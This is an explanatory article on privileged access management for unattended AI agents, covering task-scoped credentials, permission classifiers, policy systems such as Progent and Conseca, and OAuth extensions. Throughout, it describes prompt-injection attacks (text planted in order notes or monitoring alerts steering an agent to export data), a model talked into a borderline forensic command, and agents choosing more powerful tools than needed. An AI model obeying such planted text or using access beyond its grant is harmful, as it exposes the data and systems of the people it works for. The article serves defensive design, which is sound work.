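# Privileged access management for unattended AI agents: task-bound elevation, request-level recording and checks against declared intent

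## Privileged access management and what changes when the administrator is an unattended agent

Privileged access management (PAM) is the set of controls an organisation puts on accounts that can change systems, read sensitive data or grant rights to others, such as a server's root account or a database's administrator account. A thief can do far more harm with one of these accounts than with an ordinary employee's, and its rightful owner can do a lot of harm by accident. PAM products therefore lock the credentials away, release them for limited uses and keep a record of what people did with them.

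The products are based on the principle of least privilege, which holds that a person or program should have only the privileges the current job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in 1975. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) start from that principle in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* and remark that organisations rarely achieve it.

Some PAM products began as single tools. The security company Balabit sold a network device called the Shell Control Box, which recorded administrators' sessions so that an auditor could replay them like a film. In 2017 Balabit renamed the device and made it the core of a PAM suite. A year later, *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, listed the features a buyer should look for. These included control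 of privileged accounts, filters on single commands (such as formatting a disk), multi-factor login, access logs, a password vault and separation of duties. NIST stopped work on the draft in July 2022.

The term PAM has a narrow and a wide sense. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to privileged identity management* distinguishes privileged identity management, which determines who may become an administrator and for how long, from PAM in the narrow sense, which governs how people use the credentials and sessions they get. In the wide sense, PAM covers both.

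### An agent in the administrator's place

An unattended agent is an AI system that chooses and makes API calls to complete a task while no person is watching or available to answer prompts. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

At three in the morning, a monitoring alert fires because a company's production database is answering queries slowly. The alert starts an agent, which traces the delay to the orders table and concludes that the table needs an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading every one. Nobody is on shift, and the agent works only through APIs. It needs privileged access to add the index because doing so changes the structure of a live database.

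PAM already covers some software. Koot (2024), in *Introduction to Privileged Access Management*, includes non-human accounts and warns against treating all privileged accounts alike. A familiar example is the service account, an identity under which a program such as a nightly backup runs. The program follows the same readable code on every run, so a security team can grant the permissions that code uses and investigate anything else. An agent has no such code. It works from a goal in ordinary language and chooses its calls as it goes, so two runs at the same goal can take different routes. Okta, which sells identity software, argues in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) that code is the security boundary of a service account, and that an agent lacks this boundary because text can change what it does.

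Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in material an agent reads to steer it into actions nobody authorised. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker could type an instruction into an order's delivery notes and wait for an agent to read that row while investigating slow queries. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction in a public code repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them.

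In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. They treat it as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent logs in as itself with a valid credential and passes every check that PAM makes at login.

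### One job, done by a person and by an agent

Suppose a human database administrator gets the index job at two in the afternoon. She starts with no rights over the production database. She is eligible for them but has to log in to a PAM console to request them.

A human administrator logs in with a password and a second factor, typically a code from her phone. The second factor works because a thief who has copied the password rarely has the phone as well. An agent has no phone, so a team can either store the secret that generates the codes next to the agent's password or exempt the account from the second factor. If the secret and the password are stored together, a thief who copies one copies both, and the second factor protects no better than a longer password.

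Next she types a reason, saying that queries on the orders table are slow and an index is needed, and attaches the ticket number. Her reason is useful because she has to stand by it and a colleague can call her to ask whether the work could wait until the evening. An agent can probably write a better explanation than she can, but if planted text has steered the agent, it can steer the explanation too. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the approver to see facts held by the system that issues credentials, such as the task and the permissions in question, instead of the agent's own account.

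A manager then approves the request, which works only if the manager is awake and the administrator can wait. At three in the morning, either the request sits in a queue while the database gets slower, or a rule approves it without human review. Waking someone for every request helps only for a while, because people who see many prompts start to approve them by habit.

In credential checkout, the vault releases a credential for limited use after approval and logs who took it and why. The administrator's account also gets just-in-time elevation, which grants a permission only when work needs it and removes it afterwards. In this case the account gets database administrator rights for a fixed period, such as the 45 minutes in TechTarget's example. Forty-five minutes is a sensible limit for a person, who types slowly, reads each result before going on and might run thirty commands in that time.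 An agent can send thousands of requests in the same window, so the time limit no longer does much to limit the damage.

The human administrator connects to the database through a proxy that supplies the password without showing it to her, records the session and can cut her off when a forbidden command appears. With a device like Balabit's, a second person can watch the same screen live and end the session. These controls depend on a screen and a continuous session slow enough for people to follow. The agent in the index example sends separate requests, some to the monitoring service and some to the database's management interface, so a recorder built for remote desktops has no screen to record. A log of the requests can replace the recording, but someone has to design it for that purpose.

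A week later, an auditor replays the recording. The auditor sees the administrator check the size of the table, look at the existing indexes and create the new one, and can ask her about anything that seems odd. The recording is useful partly because she knows in advance that it will be reviewed. Parkinson and colleagues observe that older schemes for rationing access relied on employees wanting to avoid an audit. They write that an agent has no fear of audit, so the system has to enforce the limit itself. Questioning the agent afterwards is also a weak substitute for questioning her, because a model will readily give reasons for last week's calls whether or not those reasons led to them.

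### How much privilege stands unused

Standing privilege is a permission that stays usable whether or not current work needs it. Checkout and elevation exist to eliminate it, but organisations still have a great deal of it. Parkinson and colleagues say that identities in one vendor's analysis used only 1% of their permissions, and that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both figures can be traced to a source, but they show less than they seem to.

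The 1% figure comes from a post by Microsoft (2023), which takes it from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems. The report defines an identity as any user or piece of software with an account. Over 60% of identities had used no permissions in 90 days, and the report counts these idle accounts towards the gap. It also classes over half of all identities as holding every one of the more than 40,000 permissions available. Such an account would have to use 400 different permissions to reach 1%, and few jobs require that many. Some unused permissions are also necessary, such as the right to restore a backup.

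Other estimates are similar. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), which covers 209 million identities, put the share of permissions used at 2% overall and 3% for software. Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use* reports that Permiso found a share of 5.3% across users and roles. Microsoft was selling a remedy for the gap it measured between permissions granted and used, and Permiso is also a cloud security vendor. The evidence makes a large gap believable, but no conclusion should depend on the exact percentage.

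The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, such as to test new code, and each run receives a temporary token for the repository. At the time, the token could both read and write unless a developer set a permissions field. About 900 workflows set it. The researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged on the general ground that automated testing and deployment should not need to change source code. They did not work out what each workflow needed, so the 99.8% measures only how many workflows kept the default. The sample also leans towards workflows with a reason to write, because it leaves out repositories whose workflows neither updated the repository nor used GitHub's APIs.

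Evidence from GitHub suggests that the default setting largely determines how much access a workflow has. In February GitHub (2023) made read-only tokens the default for new enterprises and for new organisations outside them, but left existing ones unchanged. In June GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still ran with full write tokens they did not need. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, found that the share of 18,938 workflows with no permissions specified fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. All of these projects were older than the new default, so any improvement required someone to change a setting by hand.

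None of these counts concerns AI agents, and the usual remedy suits them poorly. Microsoft recommends trimming each identity's permissions to match its past activity, which is reasonable for a nightly backup. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user has given it a broad GitHub token. The token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, that work on any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. The next task, repairing a failed build, requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A single set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives the assistant more access than any one of them requires.

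Agents also use access they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### Whether the existing tools are enough

Okta argues that governing agents does not require a new class of tool. It says that just-in-time access, session recording and the other parts of PAM matter more once agents are logging in, but that the identity model needs to change so that the log names both the agent and the person it acts for.

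The essay supports this with a demonstration in which a security analyst signed in with a second factor and asked an agent to investigate a production server. The agent exchanged that login for a token that identified both the analyst and the agent. Okta's PAM product checked the token against policy and issued a certificate for that one session. The agent then connected through a gateway, the only route to the server. The sequence took 37 seconds, and all seven resulting log events include the analyst's identity.

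The most persuasive part is a test of what happens when the agent's judgement fails. The model reliably declined to read the file where Linux stores password hashes, but after a few attempts it agreed to analyse the memory map of a running process, which sounds like ordinary forensic work. An operating system policy blocked the command anyway. This is good evidence for putting limits outside the model, where persuading it can't change them.

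Okta's example is weaker evidence about unattended work. Okta says of the token, "The human had to be there for this token to exist." The agent also worked in a shell session, which existing recorders handle well. Neither condition holds for the index job, where the closest thing to a responsible person is whoever configured the alert, perhaps months earlier. Okta also argues that the login system and the PAM product should be a single platform, but it sells both, so that argument deserves less weight.

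Surapani and colleagues, whose review covers 89 sources and excludes vendor marketing, propose deciding access at each tool call. This applies an old rule called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access at the moment of use. A valid credential identifies the calling agent but doesn't establish whether a particular call, with its arguments, falls within what somebody delegated. A broad grant at the start of a session authorizes calls before anyone knows what they will be.

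Checking calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading customer records, reading a web page and sending an email can each be harmless, but an agent allowed to do all three can follow an instruction on the page and email the records out. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and list limits on accumulated effects among the main remaining gaps. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the system track what an agent has held over a whole session and give it extra authority for short periods, within bounds its owner sets. They leave open how well this would work.

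The positions overlap a good deal. None allows an agent broad standing access or relies on the model to police itself, though Parkinson and colleagues let it keep a small baseline of permissions between tasks. They differ over how narrow a grant has to be, and the index job is a hard case for Okta's approach. The policy in Okta's demonstration reflected a considered view of what a security analyst should be able to access. A similar policy for database administrators would let the agent create an index on the orders table and would probably let it drop the table too, since administrators sometimes do that. A grant for the one task would allow the index and refuse everything else, provided someone has first worked out from the task description which permissions it needs.

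## Deciding which permissions a task needs

A task scope is the set of operations that one task may perform on named resources. For the index job, it would let the agent read the orders table's statistics and existing indexes, and create a new index on that table. A person or a program has to determine the scope from a few lines of text before the agent receives any credential.

A grant can be wrong in two ways. An over-grant gives the task a permission it doesn't need, such as the right to drop the table. An under-grant withholds a permission it needs, such as the right to read the existing indexes, so the task stalls.

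### Why organisations settled for roles

In 1997 Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu proposed tying permissions to tasks in office workflows. Under their scheme, task-based authorisation, a permission becomes usable when the work reaches the step that needs it and lapses afterwards. A clerk could approve a particular invoice while it was waiting for approval, but would have no general right to approve invoices.

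Most organisations assign permissions by role rather than by task. An administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as database administrator, and everyone in that job holds them all the time. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) attributes this to the staff time needed to change an employee's access for every task. Noyan argues that agents remove this work because their tasks arrive as text, which a program can turn into a set of permissions almost at once.

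Assigning permissions to each step of a task is plausible for agents, but harder than for office workflows. An office workflow has fixed steps, so its designer can assign the permissions by hand. An agent's task is free text, so a program has to infer the steps and may get them wrong.

### A ceiling, a classifier and forbidden pairs

Noyan's system grants a permission only if three separate controls agree.

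The role ceiling is the maximum set of permissions an agent in a given role may receive, whatever its task. It is a lookup by department, so an Engineering agent may query the database, for example, but a Legal agent may not. The ceiling is the same for an Engineering agent summarising a document as for one debugging a production failure.

The task classifier is a small language model that reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. It grants a permission, without input from the agent, if that likelihood is above a threshold, which is higher for risky permissions than for safe ones.

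When two permissions are dangerous together, the combination rules remove one of them. The rules address what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. One rule removes web access from agents that can read the database, except in the Data and Analytics department, whose analysts sometimes need outside data for their reports.

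The company in the test is fictional. An earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), describes how a language model wrote 600 requests that employees in six departments might send to an agent. A separate run of a model then labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions that would suffice, chosen from a list of 15. Each permission corresponds to a credential that a company could issue, such as a Slack token. A typical request needs two to four permissions.

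Some of the department ceilings were too narrow. In the first version, 46 requests needed a permission that their department's ceiling lacked, although all 46 described plausible work. For example, Engineering, Security, and Data and Analytics could not read email, though all three receive it from outside. Noyan widened several ceilings, clarified the company policy in two places and regenerated the requests, which left three violations. A real organisation that writes its ceilings from policy documents will probably make similar omissions, so it should test them on a sample of real tasks first.

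The labels are less certain than they look. One reviewer relabelled 60 requests without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched exactly on 68.3% of requests. After the reviewer read the model's reasons and settled the disagreements, the match rose to 85%, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, rose from 0.917 to 0.967. Noyan's later paper cites 0.967 as agreement with an independent expert, but the independent labelling gave 0.917. Both kappa values are high, partly because most permissions are obviously irrelevant to most tasks.

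A task can have more than one smallest set of permissions that is enough to complete it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their APIs and found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's APIs. On Microsoft Graph, the alternative sets always allowed different operations. Severity scales don't reliably settle the choice, since Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11, so someone has to decide which extra operations would do the least harm if misused.

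### How much exposure the system removes

Noyan gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. For example, reading the database has a weight of 3 and reading a file the user uploaded has a weight of 1. The weights of all 15 permissions add up to 31, which is the exposure of an agent that holds all of them for every task. A control's score is the share of this total that it removes, averaged over 100 test tasks that were not in the classifier's training data.

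The role ceiling alone removed 27.9%. The whole system removed 84.4%, almost all of it through the classifier. The combination rules added nothing, because the classifier never granted a pair those rules forbid.

Few agents hold every permission, so an agent that already has a role ceiling is a better baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the ceiling. This is still a large reduction, and it supports Noyan's main claim that task limits can be much tighter than role limits.

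However, the score also rises when the system removes permissions that a task needs. A system that refused every permission would score 100% and complete no work. In Noyan's results, adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, and the whole gain came from two tasks where the ceiling removed a permission the task needed.

Noyan's figures also allow a rough estimate of a perfect classifier's score. After the real classifier ran, the average task still held permissions weighing 4.89, of which 0.53 was over-grant and 4.36 was needed. A perfect classifier would have to leave at least 4.36 in place, so it could score no more than about 86%. The real one scored within two points of that limit but left many tasks unable to finish.

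### Over-grants against under-grants

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the 15 types. The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained on 500 of the requests. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model from Anthropic, which saw only six examples.

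| Classifier and setting | Tasks lacking a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's standard | under 10% | at least 0.90 |
| RoBERTa-large, recommended setting | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large, strictest setting | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest setting | 16% | 0.832 |
| RoBERTa-large with a fixed allowlist for outside email | 18% | 0.940 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, middle setting | 11% | 0.842 |
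| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest setting | 10% | 0.697 |

No setting met both conditions. The recommended classifier left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed, and the role ceiling raised that to 23%. With 100 test tasks, the classifier's true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 30%, and even 14% would be too high to meet the standard. Real requests may also be harder, because the training and test requests came from the same generator and the same six departments.

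Noyan blames the remaining errors largely on permissions that are too coarse. The right to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables, accounted for 34% of the weighted over-granting. Splitting it would probably reduce over-granting. Coarse permissions explain under-granting less well, because the under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, and the classifier failed the standard on under-granting.

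Noyan regards granting too few permissions as the safer error, since it gives an attacker nothing to use. That is reasonable when an employee can approve the missing permission. An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so the job fails or waits until the permission is added some other way. If a fifth of overnight jobs fail, the team running them will be tempted to return to the full role. Noyan's design includes an observe-only mode, where the agent keeps its full role ceiling and the system logs each call it would have refused. A team could use that log to estimate the failure rate on its own tasks before enforcing anything.

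Any comparison of systems should report how often each one allows unnecessary calls and how often it blocks necessary ones. *Ajar* (2026) measured the share of each kind of call that five defences for AI agents allowed, weighting unnecessary calls by harm. Two defences with almost the same score for unnecessary calls differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

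### Why fixed prohibitions block ordinary work

Noyan also tested the combination rules on their own, as if an attacker had got past the classifier and the agent held its full role ceiling, reduced only by the rules. The rules cut the weighted ceiling by 11.5% in Engineering and Security and by 13.6% in Data and Analytics. The ceilings in the other three departments did not change because they contained no forbidden pair.

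The rules brought only a modest gain and blocked many legitimate tasks (6% in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics). They blocked so many because they check the permissions an agent holds before it starts, and a role ceiling includes far more permissions than any one task uses. One rule removes web access from any agent that can read uploaded files, which every department's ceiling allows. All 90 Data and Analytics tasks therefore lost web access, including 28 that needed the web but no uploaded files.

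Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore proposes applying the rules while the agent works. The agent could use either permission, but once it had used one, the system would refuse the other. This would have allowed those 56 tasks. Noyan has not tested the proposal, because a test needs a live agent and an ordered record of its calls.

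### Policies that limit the arguments of a call

Noyan's scheme does not cover the index job. The fictional company never lets agents write to a database, so none of the 15 permissions on the list allows it. The dataset also leaves out agents that act without an employee, although Noyan suggests giving each of them its own ceiling.

Two other systems use a language model to write rules that limit the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes one of them, a Google prototype called Conseca. When a user sends a request, a model writes a policy that lists which calls the agent may make and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allows the agent to send mail only from the user's account, only to addresses at the company and only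 with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email. The prototype writes one policy per request, although Noyan describes it as writing a new policy for each action.

The model that writes the policy receives only the request and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name and a list of email addresses. It never receives the body of an email, because an attacker could have written it.

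Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, which was to carry out any requests in urgent emails. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

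*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write rules for tools and their arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. For the index job, a rule could allow index creation only on the "orders" table. Unlike Conseca, Progent can revise its rules as the agent gathers more information.

Revising a policy is risky because the new information may include an attacker's instructions. Progent therefore compares the proposed policy with the old one. The change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that only the new policy allows. If no such call exists, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, which raises the problem of who approves it when nobody is present.

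Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, even though every expansion of permissions was approved automatically. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

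With policy updates switched off, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was still only 2.5%. An initial policy written from the task alone can evidently stop most of these attacks, provided that the task itself is not malicious.

Later results are mixed, and the systems under test vary:

- *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran Progent on 629 AgentDojo attacks. It recorded 24 successes, or 3.8%. Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, the same number as SecureClaw.
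- *Bounded Agents* (2026) saw no successful attacks against Progent, but in that test people had written the policies by hand. The result supports Progent's enforcement and leaves open how well a model derives a policy.
- *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran a standard AgentDojo attack on two newer models in the banking tasks. It never succeeded, even with no defence. A strict allowlist then reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

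Given the *aiAuthZ* result, Progent may not improve a current model as much as it improved GPT-4o. The result doesn't show that the defence is unnecessary, because the newer models still attempted some calls the attacker wanted, and the test covered only 20 task-attack pairs per condition.

Defences face a harder test when attackers know about them. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published test of this kind against a policy-based monitor, which used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held. Progent's own paper describes three such attacks, which tried to make the model add the attacker's tools to the policy, and reports that they raised the attack success rate only slightly.

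All of these systems have trouble when a task doesn't contain the details the policy needs, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Conseca can't predict the right permissions, because it doesn't let the policy model read the email. Progent can add them later, with approval. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which also derives permissions from the wording of a task. Its agent can look up the missing details before submitting the task, and if it doesn't, the system asks the user. An unattended agent has no user to ask, so it can only look up the details beforehand.

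Training can help in a different way, by teaching an agent to choose only the authority its task needs. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to do this, and its excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on tasks it had not seen. A more restrained agent would make fewer unnecessary calls, but the training doesn't tell outside controls what to allow, and Tu and Tu intend it to complement those controls.

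### When an attacker can write the task

Everything above assumes that the task description is honest. Shi and colleagues state this as a condition of Progent's design, and Conseca also treats the user's request as trusted. Noyan says that the classifier will grant excessive permissions if somebody poisons the description, and all 600 requests in the dataset are legitimate. Their published tests therefore provide very little evidence about this kind of attack.

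The assumption makes sense when an employee types the request. An unattended agent may take its task from a support ticket or a monitoring alert, and outsiders can often write part of the ticket or alert. Suppose the alert about the orders table quotes the slowest query, which contains text a customer typed into the shop's search box. The customer could have typed that the repair also requires copying the customer table to an outside server.

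Progent should handle the planted delivery note described earlier well, because the agent reads it after starting work. The first policy has no rule for exporting data, so adding one counts as an expansion. But an instruction inside the alert arrives before there is a policy to compare it with. If the model treats that instruction as part of the job, the first policy will allow the export and the checker won't block it.

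The best remedy is probably to keep free text away from whatever decides the permissions. The decision could instead depend on the alert type and the table name, which the monitoring system sets. A person could decide in advance that a slow-query alert allows the agent to read statistics for the named table and create an index on it. The agent would still receive the full alert, but the customer's words could not change its permissions. This applies Conseca's separation of trusted and untrusted context to the task itself.

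Even short fields need checking. Conseca's prototype trusts file names and email addresses, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address could carry instructions. A table name is safer if the system accepts only names on a list of existing tables. Preparing scopes in advance also requires someone to foresee each kind of job, so an unusual alert will have no prepared scope.

A trial run could catch some excessive permission requests. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in coding agents, which read project rules from files that an attacker may be able to edit. Its framework removes one requested permission at a time and runs the task in a sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission, and the framework flags the file as suspicious. A team could do the same with a copy of the orders database, where the agent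 would be able to create the index without permission to export data. The tests must come from a trusted source, because tests taken from the poisoned alert would count a run that exported nothing as a failure.

The role ceiling still applies if these measures fail. In Noyan's test, if an attacker had completely fooled the classifier, the ceiling would have left about 72% of the weighted exposure in place, less whatever the combination rules removed, because it had to cover everything a department does. An agent that only handles slow-query alerts can have a much lower ceiling, with no right to drop a table or send data outside the company.

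## Issuing, holding and revoking a credential for one task

To make the scope of the index job enforceable, a credential broker has to turn it into a credential that the orders database will accept, and revoke that credential when the job ends. The broker is the trusted service that decides on, issues and revokes task credentials. Ordinary credential checkout starts when a person logs in, but here a program sends the request, so the broker has to establish which program it is.

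### How an agent gets its first credential

An agent needs one credential to ask the broker for another, a problem that Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. A password stored with the agent would stay valid between jobs, and anyone who copied it could request whatever the agent can. Surapani and colleagues resolve the paradox by separating proof of identity from permission to act, which a password combines.

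The platform that starts the agent can supply the proof. Every agent has a runtime, an ordinary program that passes text to the language model and carries out the calls the model chooses. Companies often run such programs under control software that assigns them to machines, so it already has a record of which program it started, where, and from which files. When the runtime starts, an identity service obtains those facts, compares them with a register of approved programs and issues a short-lived certificate. Engineers call the check attestation and the result a workload identity (a workload is any running program). Because the platform provides the evidence, nobody has to plant a secret in advance.

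SPIFFE is an open standard for identities of this kind. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends it for AI agents, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The second paper is a draft by staff of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta for the IETF, which sets many internet standards. Under the draft, the identity service can vary what it issues, and for how long, according to the strength of the evidence. A low-risk agent might need only the control software's record, while an agent that repairs production databases might also need proof from a security chip that nobody has altered its software.

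The workload identity should grant no access to the database. Only the broker accepts it, and only to identify the agent making the request. A thief who copied the certificate and its key could still contact the broker, but would get no credential unless that agent had an open task.

Attestation does not show what the model has read since it started. An agent following planted text still runs the approved software and passes the check. Surapani and colleagues also warn that an agent's reach can grow without any change to its code, for example when someone connects a calendar assistant to email. They want a new tool or a changed tool description to trigger a fresh approval.

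### The index job from alert to revocation

With a workload identity in place, checkout for the index job could go as follows.

1. The monitoring service raises the slow-query alert and opens a task record with the broker. The record holds a task number, the alert type, the table name and the name of the agent that may take the job.
2. The agent's runtime starts, obtains its workload identity and presents it to the broker with the task number.
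3. The broker checks that the task is open, that it belongs to this agent, that the table exists and that nobody has already checked out a credential for it. It then looks up the scope that a person prepared for slow-query alerts and confirms that the scope fits under the agent's role ceiling.
4. The broker creates a credential that covers only this scope, sets its end time and logs the release.
5. The agent reads the table's statistics and existing indexes, then asks for the new index.
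6. A trusted service confirms that the index exists. The broker closes the task and withdraws the credential.

The broker's check is reliable only if the task record is, so the record has to come from the monitoring service. If the agent wrote it, the broker would be comparing the agent's request with the agent's own account of the job. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task into a list of required permissions before the agent requests anything, but they treat the method as out of scope for their draft.

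The log entry from step 4 records the alert, task, agent and scope, and replaces the reason a human administrator types at checkout.

### What the token standards add

Much of this sequence can use OAuth, a family of standards under which one service issues tokens that let a program use another service. A token is a piece of data that the program attaches to each request. Three OAuth extensions are relevant to a single-task credential.

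*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another. The request can name the target service and the permissions wanted. It can also carry one token for the party on whose behalf the work is done and another for the party doing it. In the index job, these would be the monitoring service and the agent. If the broker identifies both parties in the new token, the database log can show that the agent acted for the monitoring service. If the request carries only the monitoring service's token, the result is impersonation, and the log will show the monitoring service creating an index.

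The broker should also require the program making the exchange to prove its own identity. Jones and colleagues note that without this step, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. Their example returns a token that lasts 60 seconds, so the format allows very short grants.

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as "read files", which can't describe one index on one table. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replace the label with a structured description. For the index job it might look like this:

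```json
[
  {
    "type": "database_maintenance",
    "locations": ["production-db"],
    "identifier": "orders",
    "actions": ["read_statistics", "list_indexes", "create_index"]
  }
]
```

An entry grants every action it lists at every location it lists, so an entry with two databases and three actions grants all three actions on both databases. If the agent also had to read statistics from a reporting copy of the database, adding the copy to "locations" would let the agent create an index there too. The broker should instead write a separate entry for the copy that allows only reading.

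The standard sets the general format of the description, but the company must define what "database_maintenance" means and build something that enforces it. The service that issues tokens must reject any request containing a type or field it doesn't recognise, which at least prevents it from silently ignoring a misspelt restriction.

Most tokens work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how to tie a token to a secret key that stays with the program. The program signs a fresh proof for every request, and the receiving service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the key.

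DPoP does little against prompt injection. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside a browser application can use the application's key, and they treat that attack as out of scope. An agent steered by planted text poses a similar problem because its own runtime signs the harmful request. The proof also covers only the request's method and address. If the database interface receives every statement at one address, a proof for creating an index looks the same as a proof for dropping the table. Kasselman and colleagues describe another signature scheme that also covers the request's content. It would expose tampering in transit but would not stop the agent itself from sending a harmful statement.

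The standards for agents are less settled than these three. In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone else across different kinds of token. Another draft, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), would let a program discover which structured descriptions a service accepts and learn why a request was insufficient. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, so a product that claims to follow the draft may follow text that has since changed.

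Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose authorisation rules also draw on OAuth and have changed more than once since 2025. These rules cover whether a program may call a tool server, which then uses its own access to do the work. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machine. A narrow token for the tool server therefore gives little protection if the server holds the database administrator's password.

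### Accounts that exist for one job

If a database doesn't accept OAuth tokens, the broker can create a database account for the task instead. It logs in with its own administrator account, gives the new account a random name and password, grants it the permissions in the task scope, and deletes it afterwards. Because nobody else uses the account, every statement logged under its name can be traced to the task.

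Cloud platforms can do something similar with temporary credentials. On Amazon's cloud, a broker can attach a session policy when it requests temporary credentials for a role. The credentials then carry only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. The broker could keep one role for database maintenance and narrow its permissions for each job. A mistake in the session policy could not grant more than the role allows.

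Kurtz and Krawiecka define zero standing privilege as agents never holding a credential or access right between tasks. Temporary accounts can achieve this for the agent, but the broker still has to hold a permanent account that can create other accounts. This concentrates the standing privilege in one place, which a team can guard more closely but where a break-in would do much more damage. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that Silk Typhoon, a state-sponsored espionage campaign, has made the credentials of PAM providers a primary target.

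### Handing over a token or keeping it in a gateway

The broker can give the credential to the agent's runtime or to a gateway, a proxy between the agent and the systems it calls. If a gateway holds the credential, the agent sends it a request that includes the agent's workload identity and task number. The gateway checks the request, adds the database password and forwards it to the database. The agent receives the result without seeing the password.

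Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must have no access to credentials, because planted text could cause the model to reveal them. A runtime can follow this rule without a gateway if it attaches the token to each request and keeps the token out of the text the model reads. But this separation is easy to break. Many agents write and run code that may be able to read the runtime's files or memory, and the error message from a failed request sometimes includes the request's headers. A gateway on a separate machine keeps the token where the agent can't reach it.

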